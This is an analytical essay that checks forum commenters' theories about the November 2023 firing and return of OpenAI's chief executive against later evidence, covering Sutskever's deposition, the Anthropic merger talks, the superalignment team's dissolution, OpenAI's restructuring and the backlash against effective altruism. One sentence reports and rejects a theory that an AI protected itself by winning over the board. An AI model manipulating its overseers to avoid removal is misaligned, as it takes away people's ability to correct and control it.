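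The explanation that the firing was about safety against commercial speed is **partly supported**. Shear and WilmerHale contradict the simple version, that the directors fired Altman for moving too fast. But Toner, Sutskever and the New Yorker's reporting all connect the complaints about honesty with safety procedures. Ben Chancey suggested on the EA Forum that the board might be accusing Altman of dishonesty about his safety commitments, which fits the later evidence better than anything in the LessWrong thread. In the same EA Forum discussion, titotal said the directors must either be able to point to a definite deception or have mishandled the situation. The directors had a list of episodes, several of them second-hand, and did not defend it publicly at the time.

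No good evidence supports the narrower theory that custom GPTs, or the store for them, pushed the board to act. A similar claim by an anonymous Reddit writer has also gained no support. Sutskever's complaint about the DSB did involve GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced at the same developer conference as custom GPTs, but the complaint was about what Altman had told Murati.

The commenters who tried to infer the motive from the directors' beliefs about AI had trouble explaining D'Angelo's vote, because he didn't seem worried enough about AI to fire anyone over it. The deposition makes his vote easier to understand. If he was the one who asked for screenshots, he was looking for evidence about Altman's conduct, which could have persuaded him even if he didn't fear AI.

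Kara Swisher's sources blamed the firing on a struggle over "role and influence", with Sutskever at the centre. This too is **partly supported**. Sutskever testified that he had waited for a favourable board, and the reports about Pachocki's promotion and Toner's seat fit a fight over power. Her sources also said that Sutskever "got the board on his side", but this overstates his part, because other executives had reportedly brought complaints, and the directors asked him for the memo. His accusations could also be true even if he had a personal grievance.

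One commenter had guessed at undisclosed financial interests in AGI, Worldcoin or Y Combinator. The general idea has some support, because Toner named the startup fund and the New York Times reported the directors' concerns about Tigris. The guesses about Worldcoin and Y Combinator have no support. Sutskever's memo mentioned Y Combinator, but as an earlier example of bad management.

Securities fraud remains unsupported as an explanation for the firing. WilmerHale found that neither OpenAI's finances nor its statements to investors had led to it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. No charge against Altman seems to have followed, though the SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it. The inquiry is also poor evidence of fraud, since it came after the board had publicly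 accused him of a lack of candour.

Nothing has emerged to support the idea that Altman hid an alarming test result, or that the directors believed AGI was close. Q* comes closest, but no director has given it as a reason for the firing. The board was not told that the release in India had skipped a review, but that omission did not involve an alarming discovery. No director has linked the firing to the private allegations that some commenters raised, which Altman has denied. Sutskever's testimony is strong evidence against the theory that an AI protected itself by winning over the board. He testified that he had wanted Altman gone for a year and that he got the screenshots from Murati.

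## What commenters expected to follow, and what did

### The first week

Several people in the LessWrong thread expected Altman to start a rival company, and Swisher had bet that he would have one "up by Monday". On Monday he had a research group at Microsoft instead, and by Wednesday he was back at OpenAI. Bettors on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, came a little closer. According to prices quoted on the EA Forum, they gave his return a 50% chance and a new AI company 38%. One LessWrong commenter had mixed feelings about a new company. They thought it might try something more interesting than ever larger language models, but wondered whether Altman and Brockman would be careful enough if it overtook OpenAI.

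The commenter who called the firing a "one time use card" guessed that Microsoft would threaten to withdraw its money and computing power. This was a sensible guess, because OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, had lost $540 million in 2022, and was relying on a further $10 billion that Microsoft had promised in January 2023. But the visible pressure came from Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and Brockman, which meant OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to follow them.

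Another commenter had asked what a large share of the staff thought of the new leadership. The answer came within three days, in the staff's letter to the board. According to early reports, about 500 of some 700 employees had signed it, and in the end all but about 25 did. The letter shows that the staff wanted the board to go, but it is weaker evidence that they all admired Altman. They stood to lose a planned share sale, the board had given them no reason for the firing, and few people would want to be among the last who hadn't signed.

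Sutskever had not expected the employees' strong reaction either. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer read him a newspaper's claim that he had expected employees to cheer. He denied it and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". When she asked why, he answered, "That's what I thought." He misjudged his colleagues at least as badly as anyone on the forum did, although he had worked at OpenAI since it began.

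He also described a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. This helps to explain why he signed the letter, since the staff's threat only worked on a director who thought the mission depended on OpenAI surviving.

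Nobody in the thread guessed that the directors were also talking to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, then joined a call. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive.

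Toner disputes Sutskever's account. Sutskever was speaking from memory two years later and could not say what the obstacles were. But he was on the calls himself, so this part of his testimony is better grounded than most of his memo. A merger would have produced the "single clear leader in the AI race" that one commenter had hoped for.

### Sutskever and the safety team

The same commenter had considered Sutskever one of the best possible people to lead an AI safety project. They found OpenAI's original superalignment plan unrealistic and Sutskever's own thinking much better. Another commenter complained that OpenAI had promised the superalignment team only 20% of its computing power, when the problem needed all of it. Both hoped the new leadership would take safety more seriously, but the first already had doubts, because the firing looked erratic and they thought safety work shouldn't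 feel like a last-minute emergency.

Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out, lost his board seat in the deal that brought Altman back. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced his own rival company, Safe Superintelligence, the same year.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team on 17 May 2024. A Japanese list of complaints against AI companies, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, calls this a broken promise because the team had never received the resources it was due. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

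Sutskever's own departure is weaker evidence that OpenAI retreated from safety. Asked under oath why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He did not say he left over safety, though he may have been tactful because he still owned part of OpenAI. By the time he testified, he also seemed to expect less from changes of leadership. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, though worth trying.

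One commenter couldn't see Altman leading any company towards safety, because he had spent months touring the world to promote AI when he should have been in the office. A week after the firing, Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Altman's public promotion of AI. Achiam (2023) argued that safety is a negotiation over acceptable risk, and that everyone affected has to know about it to take part. He thought Altman had drawn the public in and had been "basically responsible and candid" about the dangers. This defence doesn't cover the board's complaint, which was about what Altman told the directors.

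One commenter also argued that somebody who speeds up AI for good reasons should still lose their lab soon afterwards, because then only people prepared to give up the profits would do it. The outcome set nearly the opposite precedent, since Altman kept the company and most of the people who had tried to take it from him were gone within months.

### Commercial work and the nonprofit's control

The forecast in the thread that failed most clearly was a commenter's guess that OpenAI would now push ahead on safety and capabilities, "but not so much on commercialization". OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*. The next month it added two bank chiefs to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, mentioned a possible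 listing in 2027. The company might be worth as much as $1 trillion by then, more than eleven times its valuation in November 2023.

The forecast that investors would "take the non-profit status of these companies more seriously" is harder to judge. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and employees held the rest, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. Elon Musk's lawsuit, valued at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), failed and left this arrangement in place.

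The Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company despite owning only 26% of it, because it also owns a special share, called Class N, which gives it almost complete power over who sits on the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that power. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

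One can take this as a success for the forecast. The nonprofit's powers are now spelled out in documents that any investor's lawyer will read, and investors have kept putting money in anyway. Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has a similar feature, a trust that can appoint four of its seven directors. But Bracy and Aguilar thought many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity still controlled OpenAI, and their coalition asked the SEC to make the company disclose the risks. They campaign against the restructuring, so they had reason to stress the danger. If they were right that investors would be surprised, investors had not learned much from the 2023 firing.

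Reporters describe the result differently. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had changed its structure to separate itself from its nonprofit roots. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) described a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control. Both descriptions fit. The nonprofit has legal power over OpenAI, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, and it gave away about $41 million in 2025. Its directors would risk a lot of the nonprofit's money if they stopped a profitable product.

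Many of those directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to step in to overrule that decision.

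The directors who fired Altman could use that power only once, since three of the four lost their seats. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, and an EA Forum member commenting on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought he had won "a very strong grip on OpenAI" but that his reputation had suffered greatly. The board still has the legal power to remove him, and that power is better documented than it was in 2023. No board has tried to use it again, so it is unclear whether the staff would revolt again or would accept a firing if the directors gave their reasons on the first day.

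### The backlash against effective altruism

EA Forum members worried that the firing could hurt effective altruism. This worry hardly appears in the LessWrong thread of 17 November, though people elsewhere on LessWrong soon shared it. On the first day, one member warned that Silicon Valley's Twitter users had "exploded" and that one of the friendliest parts of the world for effective altruists could become hostile to them. By Monday others were calling the firing a disaster for the movement. Some compared it to the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed in a fraud scandal a year earlier.

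Others objected to the comparison. One member wrote that Sutskever had probably started the whole thing, and that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, which did not require the company to be worth billions. Another speculated that a public break might even help, because effective altruists who could no longer hope to influence AI companies from inside might oppose them openly and end up closer to public opinion.

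There was a backlash, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Forum members then argued about whether a headline should describe the "EAs" as out. One objection was that this made the dispute sound tribal, and another was that Lawrence Summers, who had just joined the board, had said he agreed with some EA arguments.

Two months later, in *Against learning from dramatic events*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the movement had learned not to accuse a star chief executive of deception without conclusive evidence, to get its own side of the story out at once, and to be wary of overly strong boards. He pointed out that it had learned the opposite lessons from FTX. A movement that corrects hard after each scandal could end up alternating between distrusting founders and deferring to them.

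The fear that people worried about AI would be permanently shut out looks exaggerated in at least one case. Christiano has written about alignment on LessWrong for years, and OpenAI's charity gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) still wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining. We can't tell from one appointment how many other people lost jobs or were no longer listened to because of the events of November 2023.

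### Whether the firing reduced the risk

On Tuesday 21 November, with Altman apparently on his way to Microsoft, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defended in *Dialogue on the Claim* the unpopular view that the firing had lowered the risk of human extinction from AI. He expected the people keenest on racing to build AGI to get much less done after moving to a large bureaucracy. He also expected OpenAI to either turn towards safety research or shut down. In both cases, the company that arguably led the race would drop out, and everyone else would have more time.

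His opponent doubted the part about Microsoft, arguing that Altman seemed competent enough to cut through the bureaucracy and might even end up running much of the company, with more money and fewer restrictions than at OpenAI. The opponent also noted that Pixar had kept its independence after a larger company bought it. Wentworth agreed about Pixar but thought that LinkedIn had peaked just before Microsoft acquired it. In the comments under *Dialogue on the Claim*, an employee of GitHub, another Microsoft subsidiary, said that GitHub still had its own culture and far less bureaucracy than Microsoft.

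The two also disagreed about trust. The opponent imagined alignment researchers discovering a way to make AI safer but more expensive to build. Companies and officials might then ignore it, because they remembered the "doomers" who had tried to fire Altman and never explained why. Wentworth replied that people always exaggerate how much it matters when their own group loses status. He thought the board's one obvious mistake was not publishing its reasons. He asked how much the weekend had raised the chance that such a scenario would decide the outcome, but his opponent declined to give a number.

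In a poll, 31 readers disagreed with Wentworth's claim, and only a handful agreed. One reader opposed the firing whatever its effect on risk, because it did not look honourable. Another thought splitting up OpenAI would spread its technical knowledge to more companies and so speed up the race. A third reader cared mainly about whether Sutskever would end up in charge of a leading AGI project, which the staff letter had made less likely than ever.

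The most useful comment raised a possibility the dialogue had left out, that Altman might return and less safety-minded people might replace the board. Manifold put the chance of his return at 75%, and he was back within about a day. The dialogue now ends with a line added 36 hours later: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." Wentworth's argument depended on how productive Altman's people would be at Microsoft, which was never tested because they didn't go.

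After Altman returned, commenters argued about whether the directors could have done better. On the EA Forum, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing member of both forums, criticised how effective altruists had dealt with Altman. Wei Dai wrote that they had given OpenAI money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good grounds for trusting him. They had mostly refrained from criticising him, and Toner had apologised for the mild criticism in her paper. Then they had attacked him without warning, giving him no chance to justify himself. Wei Dai wasn't sure whether effective altruists should get better at politics or engage in it less.

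Gwern replied that the board had held "a pretty weak hand". Gwern thought the real puzzle was how effective altruists had got any power over OpenAI, rather than how they could have let Altman take it over, as people were asking. Gwern's answer was that Altman "gave it to them." He had co-founded OpenAI, helped design a board that could fire him, and turned down equity. Open Philanthropy got its board seat because he invited it, and he could have covered its $30 million donation himself. Gwern believed that Altman had been sincere in all this until OpenAI became enormously valuable, and then wanted the power back. Directors who had known him when he was generous would naturally have been slow to suspect that he had changed.

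Wei Dai accepted much of this but thought the board had missed chances. If Altman had set up the board because he did not fully trust his future self, the directors could have asked him to say so publicly, which would have won them sympathy when they came into conflict with him. They could have hired people who understood corporate politics. They could also have insisted that current and former employees be free to criticise the company, so that outsiders would have known why the founders of Anthropic had left.

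Gwern's account allowed for some of these chances, because he counted several earlier boards on which people worried about AI had a majority or nearly one. Those majorities look less useful given Sutskever's testimony that he had been waiting for a board less friendly with Altman, as a director could fear AI and still trust him. This supports Gwern's point about the votes, but it does not excuse the directors' silence after the firing, since they needed nobody's permission to prepare a fuller explanation beforehand.
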